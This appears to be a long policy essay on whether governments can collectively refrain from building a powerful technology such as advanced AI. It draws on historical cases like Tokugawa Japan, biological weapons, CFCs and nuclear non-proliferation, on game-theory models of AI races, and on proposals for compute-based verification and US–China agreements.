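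Howell's evidence makes Japan a poor example of refusal. The shoguns wanted to keep weapons away from people who might overthrow them, and this did them little harm while no foreign army threatened. Japan still fits the argument that military technology can stand still where competition is weak, because it went more than two centuries without a major foreign war.

The threat returned when Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42 and an American squadron entered Tokyo Bay in 1853 to demand that Japan open to trade. Some Japanese lords had begun casting modern cannon before the Americans came. By 1868, when a civil war ended the shogunate, both sides had imported rifles. The new government then built a conscript army and modern industry.

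The reversal took about fifteen years, which was very fast for such a cautious country. But although the shoguns had started to modernise, domestic rivals who had also armed themselves overthrew them. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that the winners then reduced their own risk by abolishing the lords' powers, leaving much of industry to a few families close to the government, and adopting a constitution that kept the elite in control.

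### When the objectors can vote

Most of the people in these cases had no vote. Before 1832, only about one man in ten could vote in Britain, and property remained a requirement even after the Reform Act of 1867, as Acumen's *We Have Been Here Before* notes. Tsars, emperors and shoguns didn't face elections. The cases therefore show rulers overriding their subjects or changing their own minds, not foreign competition overriding an electorate.

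Mokyr distinguishes three ways for a society to decide on a technology: through the market, through an authority such as a parliament or panel of experts, or by a vote. In a market, people who dislike a product can refuse to buy it but can't stop others from buying it. A vote gives them that power, and poor people who expect to lose can outvote rich people who expect to gain. Mokyr therefore thinks democracy and continuous innovation may conflict. The Victorian jurist Henry Maine claimed that universal suffrage would have prevented most of the great inventions of the Industrial Revolution. The economist Albert Hirschman called this absurd, since innovation continued as the vote spread.

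The inequality still works for an elected government if s₀ and s₁ are its chances of re-election. Suppose voters oppose a technology, and the government has a 60% chance of winning if it blocks the technology and a 40% chance if it adopts it. Adoption would then have to make holding office 50% more valuable to justify the risk. A foreign rival can change this calculation by frightening voters, which raises s₁, or by threatening serious harm before the next election. A gradual loss of market share does little to frighten voters or to threaten serious harm that soon.

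Voters who lose from a technology may also direct their anger at something else. *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018) found that support for Donald Trump in 2016 was higher in places that had adopted more industrial robots. It estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if the use of robots had not increased in the years before the election. But Trump campaigned mainly on trade and immigration, and his government put tariffs on imports but did not restrict robots.

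Small groups with a lot to lose often resist a technology more successfully than a broad, unhappy public. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, modelled how lobbying slows a technology's spread and tested the model on historical data. Political institutions that make lobbying harder had more effect on the spread of technologies that replaced an older one, which have ready-made opponents, than on the spread of those that didn't. In late nineteenth-century Germany, small shopkeepers persuaded the major states to impose a special tax on department stores, which Mokyr counts among the successes of resistance.

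In a recent example, American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, partly over automation. The contract they won keeps fully automated equipment out of those ports until 2030, and Trump publicly took their side. Ports in China and the Netherlands had been automating for years, but they couldn't take over the unloading of goods bound for Atlanta. German shopkeepers had similar protection, because their customers wouldn't go abroad to buy groceries.

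A group whose products compete abroad has less protection, since its customers can buy elsewhere even if its government never gives way. For a whole country, the equivalent danger is military, and it matters to an elected government only if ministers believe it will come soon. If they expect a rival to need ten years to gain an advantage, but face an election in two, they have good reason to side with voters who oppose the technology.

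## Whether racing is in the racers' interest

A government that sides with its voters against a powerful technology normally gives up some competitive advantage. But if the technology is likely to ruin whoever builds it, the government may lose nothing by holding back. The strength of competitive pressure therefore depends partly on what rivals would actually gain by going ahead, and on what each expects the other to do.

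### Two games that look alike

Grace uses a simple game to explain the problem. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. The first number in each cell is the payoff to "us" and the second is the rival's.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| We build | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

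Each side does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 9 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −1 instead of −10 if the rival builds. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −1, although both would have preferred that neither build and each get 0.

Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player 10.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
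|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| We build | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each player now does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag, but each will settle for a rabbit if he doubts the other will stay. A race is still a stable outcome, but so is mutual restraint.

With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and a stag hunt if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, a player should hold back even if the rival builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule for the lower threshold. If W is the value of winning safely and D is the harm from catastrophe, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if catastrophe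 is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) derives a similar condition for two countries. Suppose that hurrying raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and that being first is worth 10 more than being second, so hurrying is worth 2. If the shared risk from hurried development lowers each country's expected payoff by less than 2, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the reduction is larger, they can both be content to go slowly.

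Public fear of falling behind could be justified in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because in both the worst outcome is to hold back alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government gains by building even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so the payoffs have to change, for instance through penalties. In a stag hunt, by contrast, each side mainly needs to be convinced that the other will hold back, and inspections are meant to provide that assurance.

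But each side may need a lot of convincing. In the second table, holding back is the better choice only for a player who is more than 80% sure that the rival will do the same. If being overtaken meant a loss of 20 instead of 10, the player would have to be more than 90% sure.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an objection from the writer Hunter Ash. Ash says that nuclear deterrence works because a country under attack can fire back, but a country that loses the race to advanced AI can't retaliate. Ash infers that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The essay's reply is that this threshold depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with winning, not on how bad it is to lose. That's correct, but the worse losing is, the more trust restraint requires, so mutual restraint can be stable in theory and still be hard to reach.

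### No incentive, only error

Grace considers the extreme case, in which a machine would almost certainly destroy everyone, including its builder. Nobody would then have an incentive to build it, and the existence of other possible builders would be no reason to hurry. People might still build it by mistake, but spreading accurate information could be enough to prevent that, since governments that understood the danger would all refuse out of self-interest.

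The reasoning is sound, but as Grace says, few people are that pessimistic. People also disagree about the danger, and one optimist can be enough to start a race. Suppose one player in Grace's game puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the other at 60%. The optimist expects to gain 5 by building alone and will build whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist would hold back if the optimist did. But once the optimist builds, the pessimist expects −7 from building and −10 from holding back, so both build. Even the optimist expects −3 from this outcome and would be better off with a binding agreement.

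Disagreement on this scale is realistic. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this split means that researchers disagree about which game is being played.

Some people may also accept a serious risk to themselves for a large enough prize. One reader of the philosophy teacher's essay pointed out that, for an individual leader, advanced AI could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. The teacher replied that few government officials think this way now, though heads of AI companies might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might still tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging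 behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Another reply to Grace is that a rival will build the AI anyway, so it is better for the more careful side to get there first. Grace tested this with a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI built without any safety work has only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half of our safety work also protects the rival's AI. Our best choice is still to put everything into safety and give up any chance of winning, because we are better off if the rival wins with some safety than if we win with none. Grace admits that the model is crude. The result also depends on the rival using our safety research, which it might not do if it distrusted us or was in too much of a hurry.

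### How much safety a racing team gives up

So far each player has had only two choices, but a real developer can cut some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

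Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The trade-off is easiest to see if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

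se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en)

If this formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With more teams, each team is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These are the resulting chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
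|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and, surprisingly, more information all raise the risk here. Information raises it because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

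The model's most questionable assumption is that a team with the greatest enmity considers a disaster no worse than a rival's success. Someone who thinks a disaster means human extinction would be much more careful. Roussel and colleagues therefore set no limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. In their model, two states each choose between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Under their settings for a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, two evenly matched states both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses if the other does. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

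A large lead changes this. Suppose that one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both raced or both paused. If catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses but the laggard races to overtake it. So even if the leader's citizens won a pause that was in the leader's own interest, the laggard could keep racing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, is more reassuring. In their model, if the two rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

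Roussel's paper has seven authors, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper's thresholds help clarify what the argument depends on, but it doesn't show that any government has reached them.

### What rivals need to know about each other

Later work has also revised the finding that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn that they are close.

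The subject of the information also matters. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a technology. In the model, a firm gains by continuing as long as progress raises its profits proportionally faster than it adds to the risk of disaster. For example, if a month of progress would raise future profits by 3%, continuing is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster that month is below 3%. Above that level of risk, each firm would like to stop if the other stops too.

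If each firm can immediately see the other stop, neither goes past this point. If they would find out too slowly, both may continue until there is a disaster, because a firm that stopped would fall behind before its rival responded. Both may also continue if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. So it can help firms to know that a rival has stopped, even when it is dangerous for them to know how capable that rival is.

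Learning sooner whether the other firm has stopped can also do harm. At moderate levels of trust, it can lead each firm to wait until it sees the other stop, when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. This problem disappears only when detection becomes fast enough.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety improves at a steady rate. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before others react. Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race.

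All these models assume that players weigh risks and rewards fairly carefully. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but raised their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

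The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. But in an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and there were signs that falling behind had the same effect. This evidence is tentative, and the setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the game doesn't show how people would treat a shared catastrophe. If the pattern holds more widely, a government that wants less risk-taking may reduce it more by changing what a rival does than by publicising the danger.

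### One mistaken actor

A dangerous technology can also appear because one actor misjudges it, even without competitive pressure. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises when each of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the technology and act.

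Suppose that going ahead would be a mistake, and that each actor has an independent 5% chance of doing so anyway. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 23% with 5 actors (1 − 0.95⁵) and 64% with 20 actors (1 − 0.95²⁰). For the risk with 20 actors to fall to 23%, each actor's chance of going ahead would have to be about 1.3%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If governments copy one another as much as Hanson believes, their mistakes will tend to coincide. In the extreme case where they all reach the same judgement, the chance that anyone goes ahead is 5% however many governments there are, but if one goes ahead, they all do.

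Racing also makes the curse worse. In the earlier example, the player who estimated the risk at 20% drew in a rival who would otherwise have held back. A single mistaken actor can draw a group of cautious ones into a race if they fear being overtaken more than they fear adding to the danger.

By the same arithmetic, refusal is more likely to hold when only a few actors can go ahead. If each actor independently has a 90% chance of joining and keeping an agreement to hold back, the chance that all of them do so is 59% with 5 actors but only 12% with 20. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that AI's supply chain has chokepoints and that its production may become concentrated among a few actors. Both would reduce the number of actors who must agree.

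However, restraint by only one of those few may achieve little. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies approaching AI that surpasses human scientists. Each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates for all of them. When they race, they cover the final stretch in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on how much of their compute goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If just one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the group gets only part of the benefit. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario, so the comparison is more informative than the numbers. It suggests that persuading one company to slow down will achieve much less than winning a rule for all.

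### Races that began with a mistake

Sometimes competitors race because of a false belief about their rival. In *TiB 217*, Clifford summarises the researcher Haydn Belfield's argument that the United States twice thought it was in a race for survival when it wasn't, first during the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and later when it tried to close a supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Belfield fears that people working on AI will make the same mistake about China.

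In June 1942, the German physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, on nuclear research. Germany's leaders decided against a large effort to build a bomb and continued only modest work on reactors. That same month, President Roosevelt approved a huge expansion of the American project. The Americans knew that Germany had excellent physicists and had discovered fission, but they didn't know that its leaders had decided against a large bomb effort.

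British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. American investigators found strong confirmation that November in papers captured in Strasbourg. Most of the scientists at Los Alamos, where the Americans were designing the bomb, did not see this intelligence. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, learned of it and left at the end of the year. Almost everyone else stayed, including many who had joined for the same reason. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

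By then better information could hardly have stopped the project, because the factories already existed, the war with Japan continued, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Accurate news in June 1942 might have made more difference, but it would have been hard to believe, because a small programme can look much like a large, well-hidden one from a distance.

The missile gap was a different kind of error because some American leaders had good reason to doubt it at the time. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, politicians and journalists warned that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the danger in 1960. President Eisenhower had photographs from secret spy flights that showed no sign of such a build-up, though they covered only part of the country. He didn't want to reveal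 them, so voters didn't see the best evidence against the warnings.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew he had few missiles but boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages. He wanted his rivals to overestimate his arsenal because bluffing was much cheaper than building one that large. In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles, though the real number was probably about four.

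Kennedy's government publicly admitted that October that the United States was ahead. It kept building missiles anyway, and the country eventually deployed 1,000 new Minuteman missiles. By then the air force, the manufacturers and many members of Congress wanted the programme, and Kennedy had promised voters a stronger defence. The Soviet Union, now exposed as the weaker side, began its own build-up, which gave the Americans a real competitor.

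## Whether refusal can be made collective and checked

American voters believed in the missile gap because they couldn't see how little the Soviet Union had built. A government that held back from advanced AI would have a similar problem, since it would need evidence that its rivals were holding back too.

How good the evidence has to be depends on the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state has promised to refuse a technology. Cheating gains it G if nobody notices in time, and costs it L if somebody does, because the others punish it or resume work themselves. If q is the chance that they notice in time, the state does better by keeping its promise when

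qL > (1 − q)G, or q > G / (G + L)

If G and L are equal, the others need more than a 50% chance of noticing. If G is nine times L, they need more than 90%, and if G is a ninth of L, they need only a little more than 10%.

Four questions are therefore useful to ask about any proposed agreement. Two affect q: can others see cheating, and how many suppliers would they have to watch? The other two affect G: is there a good substitute for the technology, and how much would a lone cheat gain? The answers were very different for three agreements from the last century.

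### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. It prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. Many countries have laboratories that make vaccines, and these can look much like laboratories that make weapons.

Trager (2022) argues in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that the great powers could accept a ban on biological weapons without monitoring because some of them thought these weapons were less effective than others they had. This made checking on rivals seem less essential. The later convention on chemical weapons does provide for monitoring, because governments thought those weapons were more useful on the battlefield.

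The Soviet Union signed the convention and then cheated on a huge scale. In the early 1970s it founded Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, as part of a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and learned the scale of the programme mainly from two defectors, in 1989 and 1992. One of them, Ken Alibek, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

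So the convention failed to stop the Soviet Union from cheating for nearly twenty years. Trager still thinks it probably reduced the influence of biological weapons, since hardly any government will now admit to having them and scientists can't admit to working on them. This seems right, but the convention's success depends on the weapons' modest value. The Soviet programme didn't change the balance of power, because the United States could still use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

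The public had some influence in the United States. About 5,000 scientists petitioned the government in 1967 to review its policy on chemical and biological weapons, and the following year thousands of sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby. But Nixon's advisers also doubted that germ weapons were worth having, so he could satisfy critics while giving up little of military value. Soviet citizens had no say because they didn't know their government's programme existed.

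### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the government banned most of them in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

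A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had fought regulation for years, but it expected it could sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting it with the old product. Competition between firms therefore helped the agreement. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which discouraged countries from becoming regulatory havens, and rich members helped poorer ones pay for the change.

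Even so, some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air, but finding this violation took about six years. The delay was tolerable because the ozone layer changes slowly and the illegal producers were only making cheap foam.

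Ordinary people probably mattered more here than in either of the other agreements. Many feared skin cancer, and they could act on that fear as shoppers as well as voters. But giving them what they wanted was also unusually cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that America's benefits from cutting CFCs would far exceed its costs even if it acted alone, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

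### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any, and in return could get help with civilian nuclear power. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, although the treaty is only part of the reason.

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep accounts of both. They set their deadlines by how quickly a cheat could turn missing material into a weapon. If enough material for one bomb goes missing, they aim to notice within a month if it is separated plutonium, three months if it is plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year if it is uranium that still needs much more enrichment.

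Inspections failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme and failed to stop North Korea's. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran its programme partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly, but they checked only what Iraq had declared. The IAEA then designed an agreement that gives inspectors more access, but states can choose whether to accept it. In 1992, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

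A lone cheat gains far more from a nuclear weapon than from foam made with banned chemicals, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs much better inspections than the Montreal Protocol. It also depends on substitutes, such as an ally's nuclear weapons, which some states have relied on instead of building their own. Trager notes that some scholars also criticize the treaty because they think sharing civilian nuclear technology has led countries to build weapons they wouldn't otherwise have built.

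The public played little direct part in negotiating the treaty. Protests against radioactive fallout helped bring about a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, but the superpowers had their own reasons for wanting fewer nuclear states. Public opposition mattered more inside countries deciding whether to build a bomb, such as Sweden.

The table compares these agreements with a possible one on advanced AI.

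| Technology | Can others see cheating? | Suppliers | Substitute | Gain to a lone cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Many laboratories | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Small for a nuclear power |
| CFCs | Yes, within years | A few large companies at first | Other chemicals | Small profits |
| Nuclear weapons | Often, with inspections | Few sources of bomb material | An ally's weapons | Large |
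| Advanced AI | Large projects probably, small ones poorly | Very few makers of the best chips, more developers of models | Current AI, for some purposes | Possibly decisive |

Advanced AI is most like nuclear weapons, but it is harder to contain in one respect. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it and send it electronically, which is impossible with enriched uranium.

### Why proposals centre on compute

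Compute is the part of AI that most resembles bomb material. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, whose production depends on a handful of companies such as TSMC and ASML. The chips also use a lot of power. If each one needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, 100,000 need 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Data centres of this size are hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies.

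The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Its *Summary* (2026) of a paper by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describes three things inspectors might do: track where chips are, check that the chips aren't training large models, and certify tests of what finished models can do. Checking what chips are doing is harder than counting them, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. One option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, since training a large model usually requires many chips to exchange data very quickly, while answering questions can work with much smaller groups.

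An agreement also has to set its limit at a specific number. Suppose it prohibited training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and required the registration of any cluster of more than 16 chips, roughly as MIRI researchers have proposed. A standard chip from 2023 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically uses about 40% of that capacity. A thousand chips would reach the limit in 29 days. Sixteen would take about five years, so a secret cluster too small to require registration seems harmless.

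### Where compute controls leak

That calculation assumes that training methods stay the same. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months. After four more years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/64 as much compute. The unregistered cluster of 16 chips could then do in 28 days what would previously have taken it five years.

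Progress may now be faster. The evaluation group METR calculated in November 2026 that the rate at which OpenAI's base models improved at predicting text had been about seven times higher since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, though greater spending on compute could explain some of this. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering any limit on training runs or also restrict research into better methods.

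In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. People sometimes cite this steeper fall, but it doesn't show that training has become 13 times cheaper each year, because a developer can reduce running costs by spending more on training, for example by training a small model for longer. Cheaper running matters mainly because someone who already has a dangerous model can run more copies on the same chips.

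Another way around a collective refusal is to use models whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, companies have published. Nobody can recall those weights. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of these open-weight models was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity ability at six to seven months.

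Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is known as distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

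A company that can't import chips may be able to rent them in a data centre abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Open weights, distillation and rented chips are mostly problems for a country acting alone, because they depend on somebody else continuing to build better models or offer chips. If every leading country stopped, companies would have no newer model to download or distil, and inspectors could also watch the foreign data centres that rent out chips. Better training methods would weaken even a worldwide agreement, because a small group might discover them and use them in secret.

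Despite the leaks, a shortage of compute still seems to hold Chinese developers back. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. That month, Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

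Export controls may weaken this control point over time by giving China more reason to make its own chips. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because they were trying to develop alternatives, which he thought were probably many years behind. An agreement that covered Chinese factories would also have to bring these alternatives under inspection.

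### Proposals for a treaty

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is the most detailed proposal. The United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs, track chips and ban dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI. Inspectors would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. MIRI assumes this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

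That assumption is weakening as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. A secret project might therefore need few experts. But it would need chips to run its AI researchers, so inspectors might still find it by looking for compute.

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. He discussed enforcing the treaty through sanctions and even destroying a violator's infrastructure. Sanctions might work on a small country, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could cause the kind of disaster the treaty is meant to prevent.

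Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project favours slowing AI development over halting it. His "Plan A", which he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), is a deal between the United States and China to slow down, check each other's compliance, make development much more transparent and spread the benefits widely. Both countries may accept this more readily than a ban, because they would keep getting better AI. But a limit that rises over time requires inspectors to distinguish permitted progress from forbidden progress. OpenAI's leaders recently suggested limits based on how well a model predicts text, but Anthropic replied that these would be easy to game.

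Some critics, such as Leicht, doubt that governments would agree to any of this, and others doubt that it would work if they did. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that hostile states can quickly match the best models. This is a strong objection to keeping AI from other countries while one's own companies continue developing it. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that includes the countries able to build the best models, and the same is true of the objection based on distillation, for the same reason.

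### What the United States and China have agreed

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson called for a new détente based on AI arms control. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) compared the situation with the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war before they began to limit their weapons. Ferguson saw little sign of a similar agreement on AI.

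After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the dialogue and reporting channel aren't arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI and have no means of verification or enforcement. She compares them to the voluntary steps that the United States and the Soviet Union took to make accidental war less likely.

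In November Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in major military operations that use AI. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies still needed to keep their lead. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Checking it would be extremely difficult, because a drone with a human supervisor can look exactly like one without.

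By 2021, governments had spent eight years at the United Nations discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human operator, and had found almost no common ground. Trager's explanation is that arms control generally doesn't happen when it limits powerful states. Trager suggests a regime like the nuclear one, in which a few states would be allowed the most sophisticated weapons. Those states would help stop the weapons from spreading and give security guarantees to states that go without them. The great powers would then have a reason to support the regime, but it wouldn't stop them from racing one another.

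Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, also thinks a complete ban is "just not realistic". He told 80,000 Hours in an interview released in December 2025 that no major military power supported one. If enemies jam communications, only autonomous drones may be able to destroy an air defence system. Campaigners won bans on landmines and cluster bombs in the 1990s and 2000s, but Scharre says governments see such weapons differently since Russia invaded Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the landmine treaty, a clear recent case of a military threat ending a years-long refusal.

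Scharre has more hope for narrower rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people but allow those that target tanks or radar. Armies would give up less than under a broader ban, and the public finds weapons that target people more disturbing. Soldiers can also escape a weapon that targets tanks by leaving the tank, but they have no similar way to escape one that targets people. Another rule, modelled on an American-Soviet agreement about incidents at sea, would govern how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near each other. Both follow the pattern of the Biological Weapons Convention, where states gave up what they valued least.

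### Deterrence by sabotage

If rivals can't agree, they might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres or power plants. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and argued that states should try to make it stable.

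Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the prediction into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
2. China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
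3. The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

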